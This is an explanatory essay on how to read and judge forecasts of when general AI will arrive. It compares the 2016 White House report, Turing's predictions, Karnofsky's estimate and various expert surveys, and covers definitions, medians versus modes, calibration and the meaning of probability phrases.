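# Informal and explicit forecasts of when general AI arrives, and how to judge them

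## Three kinds of statement about when general AI arrives

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that matches people across most or all intellectual work. There is no agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes AGI as a family of related concepts with no single threshold.

Since the first electronic computers, people have guessed when general AI will arrive, and their guesses take three forms. A qualitative view, such as that general AI is "far off but coming", gives neither a date nor a probability. A dated claim gives a year or a number of years, but no probability and often no definition of the event. An explicit forecast defines an event and assigns probabilities to dates. A real example of each follows.

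### "At least decades": the White House in 2016

On 12 October 2016 the White House issued *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a survey of AI and public policy by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US executive branch. The council's subcommittee on machine learning and AI, then five months old, wrote the report after five public workshops and a public request for information that drew 161 responses. Twenty federal departments and agencies, including the CIA and NASA, had seats on the subcommittee, and the council's Committee on Technology reviewed the report and concurred with it. The report was therefore an official position, and much more considered than a remark to a journalist.

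Most of the document concerns nearer matters such as self-driving cars, drones, jobs and fairness, and only about a page covers general AI. It defines general AI as a "notional future AI system" whose apparently intelligent behaviour is at least as advanced as a person's "across the full range of cognitive tasks". The committee saw "a broad chasm" between this and the narrow AI of the day, which was built for single applications such as translation or a strategic game. It judged that decades of attempts to reach general AI by extending narrow systems had made little headway. The consensus of private-sector experts, with which the committee agreed, was that "General AI will not be achieved for at least decades". That forecast is the running example from here on.

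The sentence contains no year and no probability. "At least" gives only a lower bound, so a reader cannot tell whether the committee had 2040 or 2300 in mind.

In the same document's cover letter, John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, called it "very unlikely" that machines would show broadly applicable, human-level intelligence within 20 years. That statement gives a time period and expresses a rough probability in words. A footnote to the "at least decades" sentence gives the range of expert opinion as 2030 to centuries away, so some experts were well outside the consensus. The footnote also mentions a long history of excessive optimism. Its main example is Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, who predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay humans at chess within a decade, but they took 40 years to do so.

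The committee concluded from this that long-term concerns about super-intelligent general AI "should have little impact on current ...", because the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. It did recommend some investment in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. MIRI, a research institute that works on the risks of advanced AI, quoted the general AI passage in its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) and called the outcome "very promising".

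### Turing and the end of the century

The British mathematician Alan Turing gave dates for two events in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (Turing, 1950). He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which.

His first prediction was that in about fifty years people would be able to programme computers to play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions. He specified a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits, some 6,000 times the roughly 165,000 that the Manchester computer of his day held.

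Turing's second prediction was that by the end of the twentieth century, the use of words and general educated opinion would have changed so much that one could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted".

The 70 per cent is how often the interrogator guesses right, not the probability that the prediction will come true. Turing gave no odds for either prediction. He wrote "I believe", told his readers that these were conjectures, and defended publishing them by saying that conjectures suggest useful lines of research.

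Neither event is general AI in the White House sense. A program might fool an average judge for five minutes and still be useless at most intellectual work, and the second prediction is about how people talk. Turing's date also depended heavily on the event. In a BBC radio discussion in January 1952, he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance in the game with no questions barred, as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. Citing Turing for "thinking machines by 2000" omits the specific events he predicted for that date.

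### Karnofsky's 10 per cent

In May 2016, five months before the White House document, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy was preparing to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. Karnofsky (2016) explained the thinking behind this in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more. Open Philanthropy later restated this as at least 10% by 2036.

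Transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. Karnofsky knew that this left a lot to judgement, so he added a more detailed version with three alternatives, any one of which would do:

- AI able to perform every necessary function of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that becomes the main driver of such a transition.
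- AI able to do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of world wages.
- A technology centred on AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of such a transition.

He meant the term to be broader than AGI. A system that sped up science enormously could qualify even if it lacked many human abilities.

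Karnofsky called the 10% "moderately robust", meaning he was fairly but not highly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would also arrive at 10% or more. He was highly confident that it would arrive at 1% or more. It is useful to know how much forecasters expect further study to change their estimates, but few report this.

He openly acknowledged that his forecast had little support. He thought the only defensible position was to be very uncertain, and he suspected that the experts in existing surveys had answered without much thought. He relied most on long conversations with three researchers who were also his friends (Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt), and he admitted that they were not a representative sample. To show that his 10% was not just an expression of ignorance, he named developments he gave a 5% chance or less over the same 20 years, including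 meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat in the market.

This forecast has a written description of the event, a deadline and a number, but it is still limited because it gives only a minimum probability for a single date. Someone could accept it and think transformative AI more likely than not by 2030, or think the chance won't reach 50% until the 2200s. It also does not clearly contradict the White House cover letter, since general AI within 20 years can be "very unlikely" while a broader event over nearly the same years has a 10% chance.

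Some statements fall between the kinds. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early AI predictions to their original sources for Open Philanthropy, quotes the mathematician I. J. Good's 1959 guess that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means it would arrive between 1972 and 1989. Good made the guess conditional on success within a hundred years, which he considered "odds on". He therefore gave a range and a rough probability, but the probability applies to success within a hundred years, not within the range. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, said in 1977 that it would take "five to 500 years", which is a qualitative view even though it contains two numbers.

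### Distribution, median, mode and calibration

A complete explicit forecast is a probability distribution that divides 100% of the forecaster's belief among all possible arrival dates and "never". For example, Marta, an invented forecaster writing at the end of 2026, is forecasting when a single AI system will be able to do any desk job as well as a competent employee.

| Arrival | Chance of arrival in this period | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
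|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 10% | 15% |
| 2029 | 15% | 30% |
| 2030 | 12% | 42% |
| 2031 | 8% | 50% |
| 2032–2036 | 20% | 70% |
| 2037–2046 | 15% | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | |

The middle column is her distribution. Her modal date, the single most likely year, is 2029. The 20% for 2032–2036 is larger, but it covers five years at about 4% each. Her median date, when the running total reaches 50%, is the end of 2031. The median comes later than the mode because so much of her probability lies in a long tail of late dates, a common shape in forecasts of new technology. Marta can therefore tell one interviewer that 2029 is the most likely year and another that general AI probably won't be here by the end of 2029, and both statements match her table.

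*AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast AI progress, centres on 2027 because that was still the modal prediction of one of its writers, Daniel Kokotajlo. His median for the "intelligence explosion", in which AI drives its own rapid improvement, had already moved to 2028, according to *Introducing AI 2027*. The Washington Post later compared his old modal prediction with his newer median dates. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* called the comparison wrong but conceded that the forecasters had not displayed the matching figures very prominently. The same error with Marta's table would create an apparent delay of two years or more in a forecast that had not changed.

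The share of experts who pick a date can also look like a probability. In a 1972 survey that Muehlhauser reproduces, 27% of 67 British and American computer scientists expected human-level systems within 20 years, and 42% expected them to take more than 50. Respondents were apparently not asked how sure they were. The 27% is the share of respondents who chose "within 20 years", and it may be that none of them put the chance at 27%.

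Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Suppose Marta has given a 30% chance to each of a hundred different events. If about thirty of them happened, she is well calibrated at that level. If sixty happened, her probabilities were much too low. A single event can't show whether she is well calibrated, and general AI will arrive at most once. If it comes in 2028, her 30% for "by the end of 2029" will look low, but things with a 30% chance do happen. Sarma and colleagues raise the same difficulty about experts in general, who have no track record on AGI itself. Any evidence of calibration has to come from questions that can be answered sooner.

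A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. If Marta answered 30% to every question in a batch and 30% of the events happened, she would be perfectly calibrated, but her answers wouldn't have helped anyone tell which events would happen. A forecaster who can tell gets a better Brier score, which is the average squared gap between probabilities and outcomes.

### The order of judging

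Judging a view starts with working out what event the speaker has in mind, by when, and with how much confidence. For "at least decades", that means asking what would count as general AI, how many years "decades" covers, and how sure the committee was. The next step is to check the evidence for the view, including whether any claimed consensus of experts existed and what evidence those experts had. One can then put the view into numbers, as a table like Marta's or a range of such tables if the wording allows several. These numbers let one score the view before general AI arrives, using earlier events that the view implied were more or less likely. One score means little alone, so one then compares it with the record of other informal views and explicit forecasts. The last step is to check whether the forecaster has moved the date, in which direction, and on what new evidence.

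## What an informal claim says: the event, the date and the confidence

An informal claim about when general AI will arrive can include an event, a date and a degree of confidence. Most such claims leave at least one of these open, and listeners make their own assumptions about it. Two people may therefore agree with the same claim while expecting different kinds of AI in different decades.

The last of the nine forecasts in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) is just "AGI 2027." The investor Nathan Benaich publishes this review of AI every autumn and grades each year's forecasts in the next edition. The other eight forecasts include conditions for coming true. For example, one requires Visa or Mastercard to introduce a dispute rule that makes someone liable for purchases by AI agents. The AGI forecast includes a year, but no definition of AGI and no probability.

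Earlier grades in the same series show how much a written condition helps. One forecast from 2025 was that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from purchases through AI agents, and that advertising spending on agents would reach $5 billion. The graders couldn't establish either figure and recorded a miss. A forecast from 2018 was that deep learning would continue to dominate the discussion "without major alternatives appearing". The graders gave it half credit and admitted that it was "not entirely clear how to evaluate this".

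Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Can the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), sorted the nine forecasts by how easily anyone could grade them and marked this one as impossible to grade. He expects that in a year some people will say AGI is already here and others will say it is far away, with no way to prove either side wrong. In the forecast's defence, he suggests that the line may be more of an anniversary flourish than a measurement, and that the answer depends largely on the definition, since a strict one gives a late date and under a loose one AGI may already exist. The second point is true, but readers still learn nothing from a forecast that can fit any outcome.

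The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus seems to contradict Benaich directly. He wrote in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, "We won't get to AGI in 2026 (or 7)". If the two men have different events in mind, each could claim at the end of 2027 to have been right.

### The event

Forecasters who define general AI do so in very different ways. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, asks about two events. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided AI can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is reached when, for any occupation, machines "could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers have bought them.

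The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting and runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), uses another definition. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
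- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

A footnote on the same page defines the event differently, as the first year in which a commercial system beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The best person in a profession can be far better than someone at the 90th percentile, so even a careful definition can leave a reader unsure how well the system must perform.

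Metaculus, a site where members of the public enter probabilities, defines general AI by lists of tests. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* sets out the four tests in the site's question on "weakly general" AI. The system must pass a Turing test of the type used for the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges must mistake the human for the machine. It must score at least 90% on a version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions that require everyday knowledge. It must reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages. Finally, it must explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in less than 100 hours of play.

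A second Metaculus question asks about the first "general" AI system and sets harder tests, including a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to identify the machine and a robotics test in which the system has to assemble a model car. Another forecasting site, Manifold, has a copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which is settled by whichever of three things comes first: a direct demonstration that one system meets every criterion, a "confident credible statement" by its developers that it can do so, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. A company could therefore settle the Manifold question with a believable claim before anyone outside the company had run the tests.

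*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems against a well-educated adult. It starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model of human mental abilities, divides general intelligence into ten domains such as reasoning, memory and perception, and adapts existing psychological tests for each. Sarma and colleagues report scores of 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5, with serious gaps in long-term memory. Unlike a yes-or-no definition, a score lets people see progress before general AI arrives, but it doesn't give a date, because the last few points could take longer than all the others.

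Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses a less demanding definition. His "minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human thought, including inventing scientific theories and composing symphonies. To test for AGI, he would first run a large set of ordinary human tasks. If the system passed them all, teams of people with full access to it would spend months looking for a weakness. He put this more loosely on the Dwarkesh Podcast, saying that if people make some effort and still can't find a task on which the machine falls below human performance, it is an AGI for practical purposes.

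A hypothetical system, Clerk, shows how much these standards differ. Suppose Clerk can do every kind of thinking that a typical person does, about as well as that person, but costs three times as much as an employee and cannot control a robot. Clerk is a minimal AGI in Legg's sense, and it probably passes the "weakly general" tests on Metaculus. It fails the "general" tests because it can't build the model car. Its cost is low enough for LEAP, but its work is not good enough, because it only matches typical people. It falls far short of HLMI, which requires machines to be better and cheaper than people at everything, including physical work.

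On the day of Clerk's release, its makers could truthfully announce that general AI had arrived, and a critic could truthfully deny it.

### The effect of the definition on the date

Forecasters' dates for these events differ even more than the definitions do. The Decoder reports Legg's forecast, Sarma and colleagues report the Metaculus forecast, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026) reports the results of the December 2024 AI Impacts survey.

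| Event | Forecasters | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | Shane Legg | 2028 |
| AGI on Metaculus | Users of the site, early 2026 | About 2033 |
| HLMI | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
| AGI as LEAP defines it | LEAP's experts, April–May 2026 | 2050, on a condition explained below |
| FAOL | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2098 |

The dates in the first and last rows are seventy years apart. Definitions explain only part of that gap, because different people answered at different times. HLMI is a harder test than LEAP's AGI in most respects, since it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Yet the researchers who forecast HLMI gave an earlier date than LEAP's experts did for AGI. Sarma and colleagues likewise conclude that people with similar training who look at the same data still disagree widely after they settle on a definition.

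The table's 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL are 2042 and 2098, a strange gap of 56 years given that both come from one survey. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, and analysed 1,580 responses after removing people invited by mistake.

The researchers put FAOL later than HLMI, as they did in the previous survey, when the gap was 69 years. One would expect FAOL to come first or at the same time, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. Anyone who expects HLMI by 2042 should therefore expect FAOL by 2042 too.

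Individual researchers didn't necessarily contradict themselves. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that, in the 2023 round, some participants were asked the HLMI question and others the FAOL question. The wording still seems to have had a very large effect. One guess is that people asked about "every task" may think of capable software, while people asked about every occupation may think of nurses, plumbers and judges. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, but they think differences in the definitions and questions may contribute.

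Specialists also confuse the two events. Sarma and colleagues write that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the AI Impacts definition concerns only when machines could be built. When discussing the size of the gap, they also describe HLMI in words from a different survey, by Müller and Bostrom, in which machines need only do most human professions as well as a typical person. That much easier standard would make a gap of decades easy to understand, but the gap is puzzling under the AI Impacts definition.

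A sentence such as "AI researchers expect human-level AI in 2042" therefore depends on an unstated choice, and someone who prefers a later date can just as fairly cite 2098 from the same survey. Survey results usually appear as a curve of probability against time, and Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that this curve already depends on judgement. Each respondent gives only three pairs of a year and a probability, so an analyst has to fit a smooth distribution to each person's answers and then combine the distributions. Adamczewski proposes pooling the HLMI and FAOL answers. This makes sense if both questions are noisy attempts to measure one belief, but the resulting date is for an event that respondents weren't asked about.

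### LEAP's 2050 and its condition

LEAP's median date is a conditional forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked its panelists how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. The institute then asked when this would happen, assuming that it did. The experts' median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments, also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

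The 2050 date leaves out the 20% of cases in which the panel never reaches agreement this century. To put them back in, one multiplies each conditional probability by 0.8:

| By the end of | If it happens before 2100 | Including the chance that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On this calculation, the experts give the panel less than a 50% chance of having agreed by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. The conditional chance is 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so a straight line between them reaches 62.5% in about 2057. This date is rough, because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of two separate sets of answers and the typical expert may not hold both. Still, reporting that "experts expect AGI by 2050" without the condition puts the date roughly seven years too early.

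The event here also requires panelists to agree that a system meets the definition. They might take a year or two to recognise one that does, or disagree over whether it has reached 90% of tasks in every occupation. A forecaster who thinks AGI will arrive in 2045 and that experts will argue about it until 2048 should answer 2048.

### Capability, deployment and social change

Two people who have the same system in mind can still disagree about when it will arrive, because one is thinking of its invention and the other of its effects. Sarma and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, separate three stages. The first is capability, when a system with the ability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when people build the ability into widely used products and work. The third is the start of social change, when the effects on productivity,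 jobs or national security become large enough to measure.

The gaps between the stages can be long. American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the whole sector. AI may spread faster, since companies can deliver software over the internet almost at once. ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users within two months. Capable AI systems might also help with their own deployment. We therefore can't reliably predict the delay for AI from the delay for electricity, but since the gaps can be long, it is still worth asking which stage a speaker means.

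Computer scientists mostly forecast capability, while economists mostly forecast social change. A computer scientist who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Legg's minimal AGI is defined by capability. LEAP's AGI has to be for sale at a tolerable price, which puts it close to deployment. Karnofsky's transformative AI is defined by social change as large as the industrial revolution's.

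The choice of stage affects what a listener should do. A government worried about AI-designed weapons needs to know when the first stage will arrive, because a dangerous ability can do harm before it is widely available. A ministry of labour can watch for the second stage and still have time to respond. In policy exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' advice varied greatly with the definition of AGI they used and how much time they believed they had.

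### The date

The words people use for dates rule out less than they seem to. "Decades" is one of the more precise. It means at least two, counted from when the person speaks, so someone who said in October 2016 that general AI was decades away was ruling out arrival before October 2036. Anyone who repeats the White House's 2016 sentence in October 2026 as if it were new moves that date to October 2046.

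A claim that general AI will come "soon" has no deadline, so someone who makes it in 2026 can repeat it in 2030 without admitting a mistake. To get a deadline, one can ask the speaker in what year they would concede that the claim was wrong if general AI had not arrived.

"Not in the foreseeable future" is weaker still, because the period it covers depends on how far ahead the speaker can foresee. A researcher who can foresee three years of progress and one who can foresee thirty may both say it honestly. If general AI then arrives in the fifth year, the first researcher was right, since he could foresee only three.

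Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, recalled that he and his colleagues "thought AI would happen in decades or centuries", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). That phrase implies a wait of at least about twenty years but sets no upper limit. He now thinks it might take only a few years.

"At least decades" can be read as a lower bound or as a loose central estimate. As a lower bound, it means general AI almost certainly won't arrive before about 2036. As a central estimate, it means the wait will most likely be several decades, perhaps longer. Someone with the second view could have a median of 2050 and still give a 20% chance of arrival by 2036.

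When people summarise a group's views, they easily slip from "decades away" to "at least decades away". In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers put the 50% date for HLMI at 2047, so a journalist could fairly have written that they thought it was decades away. But they also gave a 10% chance by 2027, only four years after the survey, so "at least decades away" would have been a bad summary.

The White House document is better read as giving a lower bound, because it uses the words "at least" and its cover letter calls general AI "very unlikely" within 20 years. However, that bound is only the consensus view, since the footnote gives a range of expert opinion that begins at 2030.

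The way a question is framed also affects the forecast. AI Impacts asks some respondents for the year by which an event has a given probability, such as 50%, and others for the probability that it will happen by a given year. If respondents had a settled probability distribution, the two methods would give the same answer. But Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Karnofsky's 10% is an answer to "How likely is it within 20 years?", while "at least decades" is an answer to "When will it come?", so some of the difference between them may come from the questions.

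A year alone can be imprecise too. Benaich usually grades his forecasts in the autumn, and the State of AI Report promises to grade "AGI 2027" in 2027. A system released that November would arrive within the named year but after the usual grading time.

### The confidence

A well-known example of people reading the same probability words differently comes from the CIA. In March 1951 its analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who worked on the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a senior State Department official asked him a few days after its release what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

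Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the text what odds they had in mind. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest about 80 to 20. They had discussed the evidence and agreed on the wording together, yet some thought an attack very probable and others thought it improbable.

Andrew Mauboussin and Michael Mauboussin tested a similar phrase on a much bigger group in *If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?* (2018). In an online survey, about 1,700 members of the public saw 23 words and phrases in random order and gave the probability that each one expressed. Most agreed that "always" means 100%, but most answers for "real possibility" fell between about 20% and about 80%, the same spread that Kent had found among a handful of professionals. The exact limits deserve little weight because the respondents chose to take part and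 saw the phrases without any context. Kent's colleagues, however, had a great deal of context and still disagreed.

Kent proposed giving each phrase a numerical band. "Probable", for instance, would stand for 75%, give or take about 12 points. Several colleagues, whom Kent called "poets" in contrast to "mathematicians" like himself, objected that numbers implied more precision than the evidence could support. That is a fair objection to single figures, but a band can show the imprecision. Someone who can't choose between 5% and 15% can say "5% to 15%", and listeners will learn more from that than from "unlikely".

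Official probability ranges for these phrases have not ended the confusion, because organisations choose different ones. American intelligence agencies adopted a scale in 2015 in which "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses the same phrase for 0% to 10%. Holdren and Smith did not indicate in their cover letter that they were using either scale, so their "very unlikely" could mean one chance in a hundred or one in six.

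Other common phrases are harder to turn into numbers. "General AI could arrive by 2030" is true at any probability above zero, so the speaker can't be shown wrong if it doesn't arrive by then. Readers can also easily mistake consensus for confidence. The White House committee wrote that the experts agreed, but people can all agree that something is probably decades away while each remains quite unsure.

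The main sentence, that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades", has no hedge and is stronger than the cover letter's "very unlikely". Reading it as a claim of 100% certainty would be unfair, because the committee knew that some experts expected earlier dates. A fair reading keeps the cover letter's range, a probability of perhaps 1% to 20% that general AI arrives before 2036.

### The 2016 sentence taken apart

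People often sum up views like the committee's as "far off but coming". That summary combines several claims, and the committee did not make all of them.

| Claim | Did the committee make it? | What would show it false | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI is possible in principle | At most by implication | A proof that it is impossible | Perhaps never |
| AI is getting closer to it | No | A chosen measure of progress that stays flat | Any time after someone chooses the measure |
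| Private-sector experts agree that it is decades away | Yes | Evidence that they disagreed in 2016 | From 2016 onwards |
| It will not arrive before about 2036 | Yes | An earlier arrival | Any day until October 2036 |

The safest claim is that general AI is possible. Its arrival would prove the claim, and if another century passes without it, supporters can say that people need more time. Saying that general AI is "coming" adds the claim that it will arrive, but without a deadline, no amount of waiting can refute that either. The committee was more careful than many who share its view. It called general AI a "notional" future system and never wrote that anyone would certainly build it.

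It did not write that AI was getting closer to general intelligence, either. Its remark about a "broad chasm" suggests the opposite. People who now say "far off but coming" usually do mean the distance is shrinking. That claim can be tested only if the speaker names a measure in advance, such as Hendrycks's score, and says how fast it should rise. Otherwise a supporter can pick whichever measure has gone up.

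The committee's claim about experts concerns what they believed in 2016, so it could already have been false when the committee published it. Its truth doesn't depend on when general AI arrives, and a survey from that time is enough to check it.

That leaves the lower bound, which is the real forecast. It can't be fully confirmed until October 2036, and October 2026 is the halfway point. An arrival before the 2036 date would immediately prove the flat "will not" false, but it would only be evidence against the cover letter's "very unlikely".

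In early October 2026 the website Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 23 of them (22.3%) said AGI already exists, and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The poll was small, and it defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. The White House committee's definition required the full range of cognitive tasks. A system with a few serious weaknesses can meet the poll's definition but not the committee's, so those 23 people may be right about AGI without the committee's lower bound having failed.

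## What the view rests on: checking the evidence

The White House committee supported its 2016 forecast with expert agreement, the gap between narrow and general AI, and the field's slow progress and past over-optimism. People who call general AI distant still use versions of these arguments, while people who publish probabilities tend to use base rates, estimates of computing power or trends in test results. Expert agreement is only as good as the evidence behind it, so this section starts with that evidence.

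### Missing abilities

Many arguments that general AI is far off start from abilities current systems lack, such as continual learning (gaining lasting skills from experience after training has ended), long-term memory and reliability. They then claim that general AI needs these abilities and that developing them will take a long time. Only the last claim is about time, and it usually gets the least support.

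Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, makes a more definite forecast than most. Bouchard's AGI must match people in how few examples it needs to learn something, how reliably it works, how well it handles unfamiliar problems and how well it produces original ideas. Bouchard puts the chance of such a system by 2032 at well under 0.1%. Bouchard's evidence is that standard tests reward memorised answers, that businesses have gained little from AI, and that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, mostly fail. Bouchard concludes that larger language models won't be enough and that general AI needs a new approach.

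Some of that evidence was out of date within months. Bouchard cited an experiment by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, in which an AI assistant made programmers 19% less productive. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that a newer METR study found programmers working 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR thought those figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Bouchard also did not expect agents to improve rapidly. But METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human, rose from about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

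Those results come from software work, and they don't show that a machine can learn a new job from a few examples. Bouchard may be right that this ability is missing. But Bouchard also writes that there is "no telling how long" it will take to discover a new approach, which supports a wide range of dates rather than odds of a thousand to one against general AI arriving in the next seven years.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made this objection in a comment on the post. He wrote that in 2018 the approach behind today's language models existed in little more than a paper or two. Seven years later, such models could pass doctoral qualifying exams and solve new International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which almost anyone in 2018 would have called extremely unlikely. Bouchard answered that those seven years still hadn't produced AGI, so anyone who expects language models to get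 there in another two to seven years must accept that an approach takes nine to fourteen years to go from first demonstration to AGI. Another commenter, titotal, added that much of what engineers have built since 2018 suits language models and might not help a different approach.

Byrnes and Bouchard are both generalising from a single case, which is too little to rule out seven years or to expect it.

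A related mistake is to consider only one route to a technology. *Technology Forecasting*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, argues that pessimists often find one difficult step, assume that every route must include it, and conclude that the whole project will fail. For example, a system that can't store new experience in its network could keep written notes and reread them. Notes may be a poor substitute, but anyone who cites missing memory as an obstacle has to show that they are.

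Alternative routes to an ability can change the odds a lot. Suppose general AI needs three more abilities, and each independently has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years by the obvious route. The chance of getting all three is 12.5%. If each ability also has an independent second route with the same odds, its chance rises to 75%, and the chance of getting all three rises to 42%.

When general AI arrives depends on the required ability that takes longest to develop. A system that excels at law, mathematics and programming but can't learn how a new employer does things is not general AI by most definitions, and getting better at mathematics won't change that. People who extrapolate from a system's best results easily forget this.

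Such an argument is testable only if its author names a task that requires the missing ability and a date before which no system will do it. Without a named task, people may discover they were wrong only by accident. In *Updating my AI timelines*, a forecaster describes realising, while using ChatGPT and other language models, that a supposed barrier was no harder than problems the models were already solving. The forecaster attributed this realisation to their own earlier ignorance, not to any major new ability in the latest model.

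### Counting breakthroughs

Another way to estimate the wait is to count the discoveries that general AI still requires. If it requires three, and the field makes about one a decade, general AI is about thirty years away. No one knows how to check that the number is three, because we would need to understand general AI quite well to know which discoveries it depends on.

Even if general AI does need three more breakthroughs, thirty years is only the average wait. If breakthroughs come at random, at an average rate of one a decade, there is a 32% chance of getting at least three in the next twenty years. If only one is needed, the chance is 86%. "Several breakthroughs away" is therefore weak support for "at least decades" unless the speaker has good reason to think that breakthroughs are rare or that many remain.

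### How far away it feels

Reporters often ask people who build AI systems how far off general AI seems to them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that the builders' sense of this is very poor evidence of how far off it really is.

Yudkowsky began with two historical forecasts. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he was in charge of the first one. Yudkowsky argued that experts who say "fifty years" mostly mean "I don't see how to do it", and that most of them still think this two years before a breakthrough, just as they did fifty years before.

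If experts would give the same forecast whether general AI was near or far, their forecast isn't evidence for either. Suppose you think general AI is equally likely to be five or fifty years away, and that 95% of practitioners would say "decades" if it were fifty years away and 90% would if it were five. If a randomly chosen practitioner says "decades", your probability that it is fifty years away should rise from 50% to about 51%.

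Yudkowsky gave several reasons why the feeling changes so late:

- The people who know most make the breakthrough, while everyone else judges the distance from average knowledge. Fermi could see how to build his reactor three months before it ran, but a physicist outside the project could not.
- Practitioners judge the difficulty with today's tools. Yudkowsky estimated, partly from replies on Twitter, that one graduate could do in a week whatever the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier.
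- Work at the frontier always feels hard, because companies don't pay high salaries for easy work. A researcher who waits for the job to feel easy will wait until the end.

Yudkowsky also described a conference panel at which well-known researchers agreed that general AI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive achievement that they were very confident no one could manage in the next two years. After a silence, two panelists answered tentatively. One named a robot that puts away dishes without breaking them, and the other said that programs then scoring 50% to 60% on Winograd schemas, the everyday-knowledge questions that later became part of Metaculus's test, would not reach 80% to 90%. Within months a paper reported about 70%, which was consistent with the prediction but showed that scores were rising fast. Yudkowsky was more interested in the silence.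 He argued that someone who knows what AI can't do in ten years should find it easy to list things it can't do in two.

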